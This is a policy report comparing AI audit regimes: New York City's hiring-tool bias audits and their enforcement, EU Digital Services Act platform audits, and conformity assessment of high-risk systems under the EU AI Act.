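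Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools might have treated groups similarly, or employers with worse results might have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The published audits aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because employers with bad results had more reason not to publish.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the published audits they could find by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 bias audits, which is few for a city with so many employers, although several employers may use the same audit.

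For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors about New York City's bias audit system. According to Gerchick and colleagues, even some auditors who have conducted these audits argue that the audits don't evaluate hiring tools holistically.

### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), DCWP's then commissioner told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to develop that expertise. She also said that few people had complained.

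In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, studied the agency's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in 75% of the calls about hiring tools, the complaint never reached DCWP. The 311 service told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

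The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers obey the law, because even with a working telephone line, applicants could hardly complain about software nobody had told them about.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated a DCWP review of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that had published none.

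DCWP had not used its formal enforcement workbook for the review or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. The Comptroller also found that the agency could look for violations without waiting for complaints but rarely did. Wright and colleagues, however, had read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate proactively.

### The city's response

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of published audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. Timko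 and Schmidt, who report this response, work for a consultancy that advises employers on such audits.

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in 2026. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) told companies to reassess their compliance. By November the mayor had expanded DCWP's budget and staff, and the agency had a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The expansion could ease the agency's shortage of resources, but DCWP won't find many of the employers that publish nothing unless it also reconsiders its refusal to search for them.

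The rule appears not to have changed. In August 2026, DCWP's web page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no amendment. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit duty. The proposed rules that WilmerHale describes concern hidden fees and AI chatbots.

### Can people check and compare the results?

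A narrow calculation has advantages for a legislature. Two auditors with the same table of applicants should get the same ratios, but they couldn't be expected to agree if the law required them to judge whether a tool is "fair". Readers can also repeat the arithmetic, because employers must publish the numbers behind it.

Published figures let readers find errors, such as one in an example in the city's own rule. A table of racial groups lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, giving a selection rate of 50% and a ratio of 0.97. The next table splits the same group into 205 men and 190 women, of whom the tool selected 90 and 82. That makes 172 out of 395, a rate of 44% and a ratio of 0.84. The 13 extra applicants in the first table can't account for 32 extra selections. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, gives readers no figures to check.

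Comparing employers is harder. One may use three years of its own data, while another uses pooled data from several industries. A third may use test data, for which DCWP sets no requirements beyond an explanation of where the data came from. A ratio of 0.95 from the third employer isn't necessarily better than 0.85 from the first. There is also no central register, so a researcher has to search employers' websites one at a time.

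In their review, the Comptroller's staff found problems that DCWP had missed, which supports the claim that outsiders can check these audits. But many of the problems involved questions that a formula can't settle, such as whether the auditor was independent. The evidence on whether the law achieves its main purpose is weaker still. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or had no effect.

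Connecticut's legislature drew on New York's approach for a law that takes effect in October 2027, but left out the compulsory audit. Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that employers there will have to tell applicants about the tools, and that courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. This may encourage employers to test their tools, but it doesn't require them to use a common formula or publish the results.

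## Audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors broad access, whereas New York City's law gives them no right to examine the software that produces the numbers they audit. DSA auditors must judge whether a company complies with each of its duties, but most of these duties come without a formula like the one in New York City's law.

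The DSA covers online services such as marketplaces, app stores and social networks. Its audit duty applies only to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies use AI to rank posts, choose advertisements and find illegal content, so checking whether they obey the Act partly involves auditing their AI.

Article 37 of the Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, used a power in the Act to set detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). The regulation turns many of the accountants' concepts, such as reasonable assurance and materiality, into legal duties.

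### What the audit covers

The auditor must assess whether the platform meets every duty in the Act's third chapter that applies to it. For example, the platform must write clear terms and conditions, act on reports of illegal content, tell users why it removed their posts and let them complain. It must label advertisements, explain how its recommender system chooses what each user sees, and offer a version of that system that doesn't rely on profiling. Every year it must assess "systemic risks" from its service, such as harm to elections or to minors, and take effective measures against those risks.

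Some platforms also sign voluntary codes of conduct, for example on hate speech. The auditor must then check whether the platform keeps its commitments and give a separate opinion on each code it has signed.

The platform and the auditor must list all the audited duties in a written agreement, which the auditor attaches to the report. Each audit period starts immediately after the previous one ends, so a platform can't choose to have only a favorable month examined. The auditor must record a breach even if it lasted for only part of the period.

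### Accountants' concepts as legal duties

Auditors must reach every conclusion with reasonable assurance and can't offer limited assurance as a cheaper alternative. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, an article in a Rutgers law journal, Zornetta (2026) notes that few precedents exist for applying such a high standard to a company's qualitative systems. One respondent to the Commission's consultation had asked for limited assurance instead.

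Before testing, the auditor must analyse the inherent, control and detection risks for each duty. These are the components of the audit-risk formula, but the European Commission doesn't ask auditors to multiply them. The analysis must reflect the service and its users, because a video platform popular with children has different risks from a marketplace. Auditors should also draw on earlier audits and published reports about similar platforms.

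The auditor also sets a materiality threshold for each duty in advance, in numbers or in words. No official thresholds exist. *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, the accounting firm BDO's audit of the social network X for 2024–25, applied no threshold to the duty to give authorities a single point of contact, which either exists or doesn't. But an auditor who checks how quickly a platform handles complaints has to decide how many late answers to allow.

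Auditors have far stronger access rights than in New York. Before the audit begins, the platform must describe its internal controls and explain its relevant algorithms. During the audit, it must provide all necessary data, including personal data, without undue delay, and give access to its computer systems, testing environments, staff and premises. These access rights extend to subcontractors, such as content moderation firms. The auditor could therefore get both the technical access that Casper and colleagues want and the interviews that Chiodo considers most important.

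The definition of a misstatement includes errors in the testing environment that a platform provides to its auditor. A test version of a recommender system that behaved better than the real one would count as a misstatement, just like a false number in a document.

For every duty, the auditor must test the platform's internal controls and analyse evidence of compliance. The auditor has to test compliance directly, including by testing algorithms, only if they have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary. Doubts may come from the auditor's own scepticism, official reports and guidance, or events during the audit. In the explanatory recitals before the rules, the Commission suggests reproducing a platform's accuracy figures, collecting data from the live service and trying to defeat its safeguards. If a platform offers a chatbot based on a large language model, the auditor should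 first assess its controls and then choose tests based on how robust those controls are.

Evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but the auditor decides what is reliable. If the platform has to publish figures, the auditor must also assess whether they contain material errors or omissions.

The platform may not interfere with the choice of sample, and the auditor must justify the sample's size and the sampling method. The sample must represent the whole period being audited and take account of changes to the service, personalisation and vulnerable groups. Suppose 5% of a platform's users are minors, and a safety setting fails for one minor in five. The setting then fails for 1% of all users, so a random sample of 100 users has about a 37% chance of missing the fault. A separate sample of only 20 minors has about a 1% chance of missing it.

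### Who may audit a platform

An auditing organisation must have expertise in risk management and the relevant technology, and must follow suitable professional standards. It also has to meet three specific conditions on independence:

- It hasn't provided the platform with non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and promises not to for 12 months afterwards.
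- It hasn't audited the platform under the Act for more than ten consecutive years.
- Its fee doesn't depend on the result.

The first condition is stricter on self-review than New York's rule. According to the Commission's recitals, even a one-off test of a platform's content moderation for internal purposes counts as a non-audit service. But the firm that audits the platform's financial accounts may also do the DSA audit. There is no limit on how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client, and ten years is long enough for auditors and the platform's employees to become very familiar with each other.

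Nobody accredits DSA auditors, so the platform itself must check that an organisation qualifies before hiring it. If several firms work together, each must be independent, but they can combine their expertise to qualify.

The next audit must check whether the platform followed these rules the year before. If the platform keeps the same auditor, that auditor has to assess a process that led to its own appointment, and must explain in the report how it stayed objective. This is common. Of the 19 platforms and search engines that had published two rounds of reports by late 2025, only AliExpress and X had changed auditors, according to Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

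Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm. Zornetta adds that many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms they audited.

A platform that receives an audit opinion that is not fully positive has one month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. It may decline them if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, but it must first make its own legal findings rather than rely on the audit alone.

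### One breach makes the whole opinion negative

The auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each duty. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about the platform's benchmarks. "Negative" means it didn't comply.

The auditor then combines these conclusions into an overall opinion, which is positive only if every conclusion is positive. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The DSA has no equivalent of the "except for" conclusion in ISAE 3000, so a platform that breaks one duty gets the same overall opinion as one that breaks 20.

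This rule explains a strange pattern in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which counts the results of the second round:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |
| Platforms with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% (19 of 23) |

The share of negative conclusions almost halved, but the share of negative opinions hardly changed. At the average rate of 6%, a platform with 75 applicable duties would have four or five negative conclusions, and it would have to correct all of them to avoid a negative opinion. In the second round, only the adult site Stripchat got a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat got a positive opinion with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Temu and XNXX had published no report by December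 2025.

KPMG itself audits platforms under the Act, including TikTok, AliExpress and Amazon's store in the first round, and it benefits if people believe that audits make platforms improve. Its count also has technical limits. The percentages leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, and four of the 23 platforms were new to the second round. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of them, but its auditor gave one conclusion per article of the Act. KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty in the article, so a single problem could count several times.

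Counts from the first round also disagree. Zornetta lists breaches at eight of the 19 platforms, which is hard to reconcile with KPMG's 84%. The list shows no breaches for Zalando, but the article later describes the retailer as non-compliant on transparency reports. The general improvement KPMG reports may be real, but small differences between platforms or years don't mean much.

The worst results concerned the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they had reported and how they could challenge the decision. On this duty, 43% of second-round conclusions were negative, up from 15%. KPMG found no negative conclusions on recommender systems. On the main duty to assess systemic risks, 5% were negative, 45% were positive with comments, and auditors reached no conclusion in another 18% of cases. Platforms may be better at assessing risks than at sending notifications,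 but it is also easier for an auditor to fail a platform for a missing notification than for an inadequate assessment of its effect on elections.

### Criteria from the platform's own benchmarks

The Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" way but sets no time limit, so auditors need a more specific criterion. Under the Delegated Regulation, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them.

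According to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, EY's first audit of Facebook generally copied the text of the Act as its criteria and added Facebook's own definition of a term where there was one. Facebook defined "timely" decisions on complaints as 72 hours. The Act also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour regional block. Under its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate.

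An auditor who considers a benchmark too weak can object, but the objection may have little effect on the audit's conclusion. According to one of the Commission's recitals, the conclusion should be "positive with comments" if a platform meets its own benchmark and the auditor has remarks about that benchmark. If Facebook had set its threshold at 50 violations a year and suspended everyone who reached it, an auditor following this recital could criticise the threshold and still conclude that Facebook complied.

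Holznagel argues that auditors must assess compliance with the Act rather than with the platform's interpretation of it, and may use the platform's benchmarks only as compatible metrics. This reading is better because Article 37 requires an assessment of the legal duties, and the Delegated Regulation can't override that requirement. But the recital gives cautious auditors a reason to defer to their clients.

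According to Zornetta, major audit firms warned during the Commission's 2023 consultation that leaving auditors to define the criteria would make platforms harder to compare and could undermine auditors' independence. An auditor who chooses the standard can make a client pass by choosing an easy one. The Commission still left the criteria open so that good practices could develop.

An auditor can develop more precise criteria without waiting for the Commission. When FTI Consulting examined whether X's terms and conditions were in clear language, it ran readability tests and published the benchmark it used. Readers could therefore see how FTI had reached its conclusion, even if they disagreed with the benchmark.

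### How auditors checked algorithms

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared four first-round audits to see how auditors checked the same duties on different platforms. Two team members read each report in full, and the team recorded the methods, evidence, limitations and conclusions for three duties.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
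|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender system chooses content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that users could easily find and change the option | Couldn't confirm that the options worked throughout the whole period |
| Show no profile-based advertisements to users who are known to be minors | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users stated; Meta showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors | Didn't examine how TikTok determines age, because of a Commission investigation |
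| Don't target advertisements with sensitive data, such as health or political views | Checked that advertisers couldn't select sensitive categories | Noted that contracts made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements with banned keywords |

EY's comparison of YouTube's recommendations is the most direct test in the table. It shows that the options have an effect, but EY did not report its size. The check on Meta's advertising is much weaker, because a contract shows who is responsible for a violation but not whether one occurred. None of the advertising checks would detect targeting that uses a substitute for sensitive data. For example, an advertiser who can't select "diabetes" might still reach many of the same people by targeting an interest in sugar-free recipes.

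Solarova and colleagues also found that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it couldn't verify something, while YouTube received positive conclusions for claims without published statistics. If that pattern continued, auditors would have a reason not to disclose the limits of their tests. The Facebook and Instagram reports were almost identical, even though people use the two services differently.

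Solarova and colleagues recommend tests with simulated users. An auditor could, for example, create several accounts for simulated 15-year-olds, have some watch football videos and others watch make-up tutorials, and compare the advertisements they receive. If the advertisements matched the accounts' interests, the platform might be profiling minors. Earlier researchers used artificial accounts to test TikTok's explanations of its recommendations. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have missed this error.

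Simulated users have weaknesses too. Session length or account settings can change the result, so two careful auditors might disagree. The study covers only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. Solarova and colleagues also acknowledge that their technical background may lead them to emphasise technical gaps.

But other evidence supports their main criticism. Holznagel found that EY's audit report on YouTube gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and that KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. EY explained that it had examined the algorithms only as far as the Act required. That limit is reasonable for auditing the duty to publish a description of a recommender system, but less so for the duty to assess systemic risks, because many of those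 risks come from the system's design.

For those risks, auditors mostly checked that the platform had a documented process. Platforms must, for example, assess risks before they launch a feature that could have a critical impact. Albert describes three first-round audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, in which auditors recommended clearer policies on when to carry out such an assessment but didn't name a feature that should have had one. The Delegated Regulation requires auditors to go further and analyse whether the platform's measures are effective, including by comparing how the platform dealt with the risks before and after it introduced the measures.

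Auditors found more definite problems when they could check numbers. According to Zornetta, Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to its internal data and got different figures from those in the company's transparency report. Deloitte also found errors in Booking.com's count of official orders concerning unsafe or illegal products, and it couldn't verify LinkedIn's figures because the company had no documented list of the systems that produced them. Few auditors compared transparency reports with the Commission's public database of moderation decisions, which might have revealed more errors.

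Most first-round auditors used ISAE 3000, but the auditors of X and Wikipedia didn't. Wikipedia's auditor also found that the platform complied with a rule on report templates that hadn't yet taken effect.

In the second round of audits, auditors still varied in how clearly they described their tests. KPMG found that auditors of recommender systems always examined at least some evidence of compliance directly, because no platform's internal controls were mature enough to rely on alone.

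### Duties under investigation

In the first round of audits, auditors gave no conclusion on systemic risks for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission was investigating those platforms. According to Zornetta's table, investigations prevented a verdict on 53 duties across the four platforms, including 14 each for Facebook and Instagram.

The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had recommended this approach. It reasoned that the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

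Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no exception for investigations. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so the platform had not prevented the audit. In Holznagel's view, an investigation is a reason for doubt, which should lead to more tests rather than none. The Commission's list of reasons for doubt doesn't mention investigations, but it isn't exhaustive.

The Act lets auditors explain why they couldn't audit a particular element, but a Commission investigation may not prevent them from auditing it. An auditor with access to a platform's systems can check whether its advertising archive is complete without seeing the Commission's files. Judging whether measures against a risk to elections are adequate is harder, but the auditor could still reach a conclusion on the available evidence and warn that the Commission might disagree.

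These gaps can last for years. KPMG counted 15 investigations under the Act as of January 2026. Only three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. As long as auditors wait for the Commission to finish its investigations, the duties that most concern it will go without an independent audit.

### X changes its auditor

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over systemic risks. FTI Consulting still reached conclusions on these risks in its first-round audit of X, which departed from the industry's approach. Albert reports that FTI was the only first-round auditor to give any negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

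FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from data but didn't produce it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves up more borderline content but shows it to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a way to reduce risk, and expected it to consider that leaving the content up could also create risk.

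FTI was sometimes more lenient than the regulator. It found that X complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data, while the Commission had preliminarily found that X did not. The accounting firms want to avoid such conflicts, but this one didn't stop the Commission from pursuing its case.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO for the second round.

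BDO considered 75 duties and gave a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 of them. Another 14 concerned situations that had not arisen during the period, so BDO checked only the design of X's processes. BDO gave no conclusion on the remaining ten, which the Commission was investigating. Those ten included the risk duties on which FTI had reached negative conclusions.

BDO nevertheless gave X a negative overall opinion because it lacked evidence, and wrote that the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". This doesn't fit the Delegated Regulation, under which a negative opinion needs at least one negative conclusion. A lack of evidence calls for an explanation rather than a finding of non-compliance. EY also lacked evidence for Facebook and Instagram, and gave no overall opinion. One of the 19 negative opinions KPMG counted therefore doesn't mean that the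 auditor found a breach.

Albert argues that X replaced FTI with an auditor it could expect to withhold judgement. X's switch to BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, supports this but doesn't prove X's motive. Companies can have good reasons to change auditors, and some EU audit rules require periodic changes. The DSA limits how long a platform can keep an auditor, but it doesn't prevent it from dropping one after a single critical report.

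In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, including those on its advertising archive. BDO had given no conclusion on the archive because of the investigation. The case on systemic risks was still open.

### The third round

Platforms published their second-round reports in late November and early December 2025. The third round, due in late 2026, covers 2025–26 and has a wider scope, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Auditors will examine commitments under the Code of Conduct on Disinformation for the first time. They should also report on all seven platforms that signed the code on hate speech, although only five included those results in their second-round reports. New rules on researchers' access to data will give auditors more detailed requirements to check.

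The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, published in July 2025, could reduce auditors' dependence on platforms' own benchmarks. The general duty to keep minors safe previously required only "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and the guidelines describe much more specific ones. For example, platforms shouldn't rely only on the age users state, and should turn off location tracking and AI features by default for minors. The guidelines aren't binding, so a platform may depart from them and explain why, and its auditor will have to decide whether to accept the explanation.

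## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires a check before a company sells an AI system or puts it into use, whereas auditors of large platforms review the past year of operation. For most of the systems covered, the company that built the system does the check itself.

The Act calls this check a conformity assessment and requires it for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing. AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety laws already regulate, such as a medical device or a lift. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must arrange the assessment.

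A vendor that sells software for ranking job applicants would therefore have to assess it before selling it to anyone in the EU.

### What the provider must show

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set the assessment criteria, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI.

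The risk management system must address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) observes that treating rights as equal to product safety makes the task considerably more complicated. Engineers can measure how quickly a lift stops, but they have no comparable way to measure how much unfairness a recruitment tool may cause.

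The Act sets few numerical thresholds. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that the law directly requires accuracy only for high-risk systems, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of it. The vendor has to choose both what to measure and the minimum acceptable score. If 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable for a job, software that rejects everyone is 95% accurate but finds none of the suitable applicants. The vendor would learn more from measuring the share of suitable applicants that the software finds, and whether that share differs between men and women.

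*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the legal requirements into smaller ones to make them easier to check, and uses established standards and practices to match each with activities that could verify it. One reason for the work was that EU countries were unevenly prepared to check compliance. The mapping can help a provider or an authority plan an assessment, but it has no legal force.

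### Which procedure applies

Article 43, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, sets out two procedures for the uses in Annex III. The provider either assesses its own system through internal control (Annex VI) or has a notified body assess it (Annex VII). Notified bodies are outside assessors that EU countries designate and report to the European Commission.

| System | Who assesses it |
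|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law |

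Biometric systems identify people remotely, categorize them by physical traits, or infer their emotions. A vendor of AI recruitment software doesn't need a notified body, and neither does a bank that builds its own model to score loan applicants. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the vast majority of Annex III systems will probably go through internal control.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act make clear that AI in regulated products does not always need an outside assessment, although the same paper says that all such AI will need one. A manufacturer can still assess its own product if the product's safety law allows this for products built to harmonised standards, and if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

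The Commission can move other Annex III uses to the notified-body procedure without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies are available to take on the work.

### Internal control

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a provider following Annex VI first verifies that its quality management system meets the requirements of Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

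The recruitment vendor's documentation would describe the training data, the tests and their results, and how an employer's staff can overrule a ranking. If the documentation listed tests on applicants with disabilities, the vendor would have to confirm that it had run them. Annex VI doesn't set a sample size, require particular tests or specify which employees should do the checking.

The vendor then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to authorities on request, but doesn't have to publish it. A rejected applicant could find the tool in the database but not read the evidence behind the declaration.

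The provider must repeat the conformity assessment if it substantially modifies the system. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The vendor of a ranking model, for example, could describe in advance how it will retrain the model and how far the model's behaviour may shift.

### What a notified body examines

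Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation of the AI system. The assessment therefore goes further than an audit for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. For example, if a company sells software that infers shoppers' emotions from their faces, the notified body would check whether the company has a sound procedure for testing it and whether the software itself meets the Act's requirements.

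The notified body has more access than most outside evaluators of AI:

- It gets full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary for its task, if appropriate through a remote connection.
- It can demand more evidence or more tests from the provider. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- It can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only if this is necessary, all other reasonable ways to verify conformity have proved insufficient, and it has given reasons for its request.

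The condition on access to the model protects trade secrets, but it could also discourage a cautious assessor from requesting access. Casper and colleagues' argument about the limits of black-box access is a good reason to request it.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and can be renewed. If the training data doesn't meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The notified body also periodically audits the quality management system, can enter the places where the provider develops and tests its AI, and may run further tests. The provider must report planned changes to the quality management system and any changes to the AI system that could affect its compliance.

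### Independence of notified bodies

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, although the body may use those it needs for its own operations. They also may not do work that could compromise their judgement, specifically including consultancy. The body must have enough staff with relevant experience to judge any work it gives to outside experts.

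These rules are stricter about notified bodies reviewing their own work than about their financial interest in pleasing the providers they assess. The provider usually chooses the notified body and pays it, and Article 31 doesn't limit how much of a body's income may come from one client or how many years it may assess the same provider. But a provider can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and a body that refuses a certificate must tell the others, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

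In some cases, the provider can't choose its notified body. *Article 43 conformity assessment*, a copy of the Act's text, shows that a public authority acts as the notified body if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the biometric system. The 2026 amendments add another case. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most general AI models, now oversees many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission must assign it to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays for the assessment, but it can't reward a lenient assessor by hiring it again.

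It is less clear who will do this work, because no country had formally designated a notified body under the Act by early 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*. The amendments therefore let notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in those products, if an authority has checked the bodies against the main rules on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

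A designation covers only certain types of AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which contains the amendments, lists codes for uses and technologies. An assessor of the emotion software would need the code for emotion recognition, and the technology codes include one for systems that process images and video. Agentic AI falls under "emerging AI technologies". The codes should stop a body that understands X-ray software from assessing a voice-recognition system it doesn't understand.

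### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A provider can follow a harmonised standard instead of working out for itself what the Act's general wording requires. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write the standard, reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Under Article 40, authorities must then presume that a system that conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Until it is cited, the standard is technical advice and does not create this presumption.

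The standard is voluntary, but a provider that shows compliance in another way has to justify its methods. The presumption of conformity is also rebuttable. If an authority finds that a recruitment tool discriminates, the vendor cannot settle the matter merely by citing the standard. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so following a cybersecurity standard does not create a presumption that the provider has met the requirements on biased data.

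The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025.

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only standard that providers can now rely on. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it. The other standards were still in development that month.

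EN 18286 supports a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management, but not with Articles 9 to 15. The recruitment vendor can therefore have its procedures presumed adequate, but not its data, accuracy or human oversight. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't fill this gap. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes EN 18286 as a home-grown European standard in which "quality" means compliance with the regulation, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set many of its own objectives.

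The lack of harmonised standards matters most for biometric systems, because a provider can assess its own system only if it has fully applied such standards or common specifications. If neither is available when the rules take effect, a company that provides emotion recognition software, for example, will need a notified body to assess it.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a careful voluntary assessment of a system for recognising emotions in faces, using a catalogue of AI tests from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The paper concludes that the assessment wouldn't satisfy the Act, because no harmonised standards had yet been cited and the catalogue doesn't replace the Act's procedures. EN 18286 has since slightly reduced the first obstacle, but the second remains.

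Whoever writes the standards will in practice decide much of what a self-assessing provider has to prove. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards are developed, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

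### When the rules apply

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply on the same day, but a few days earlier, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI had postponed them, partly because the standards and national authorities weren't ready.

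| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin to apply to high-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 28 January 2028 | Existing notified bodies for regulated products must have applied for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Providers and users of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

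Recruitment vendors therefore do not have to carry out a conformity assessment under the Act in late 2026, and there is no evidence yet on how well either procedure works.

Many systems will also not have to meet the first deadline. A vendor that lawfully sells a recruitment tool to even one employer before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same tool to private employers without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. This gives vendors a reason to launch early. A company that updates its software every few months may not benefit for long, but it could delay an improvement, such as a fix for biased rankings, to avoid an assessment.

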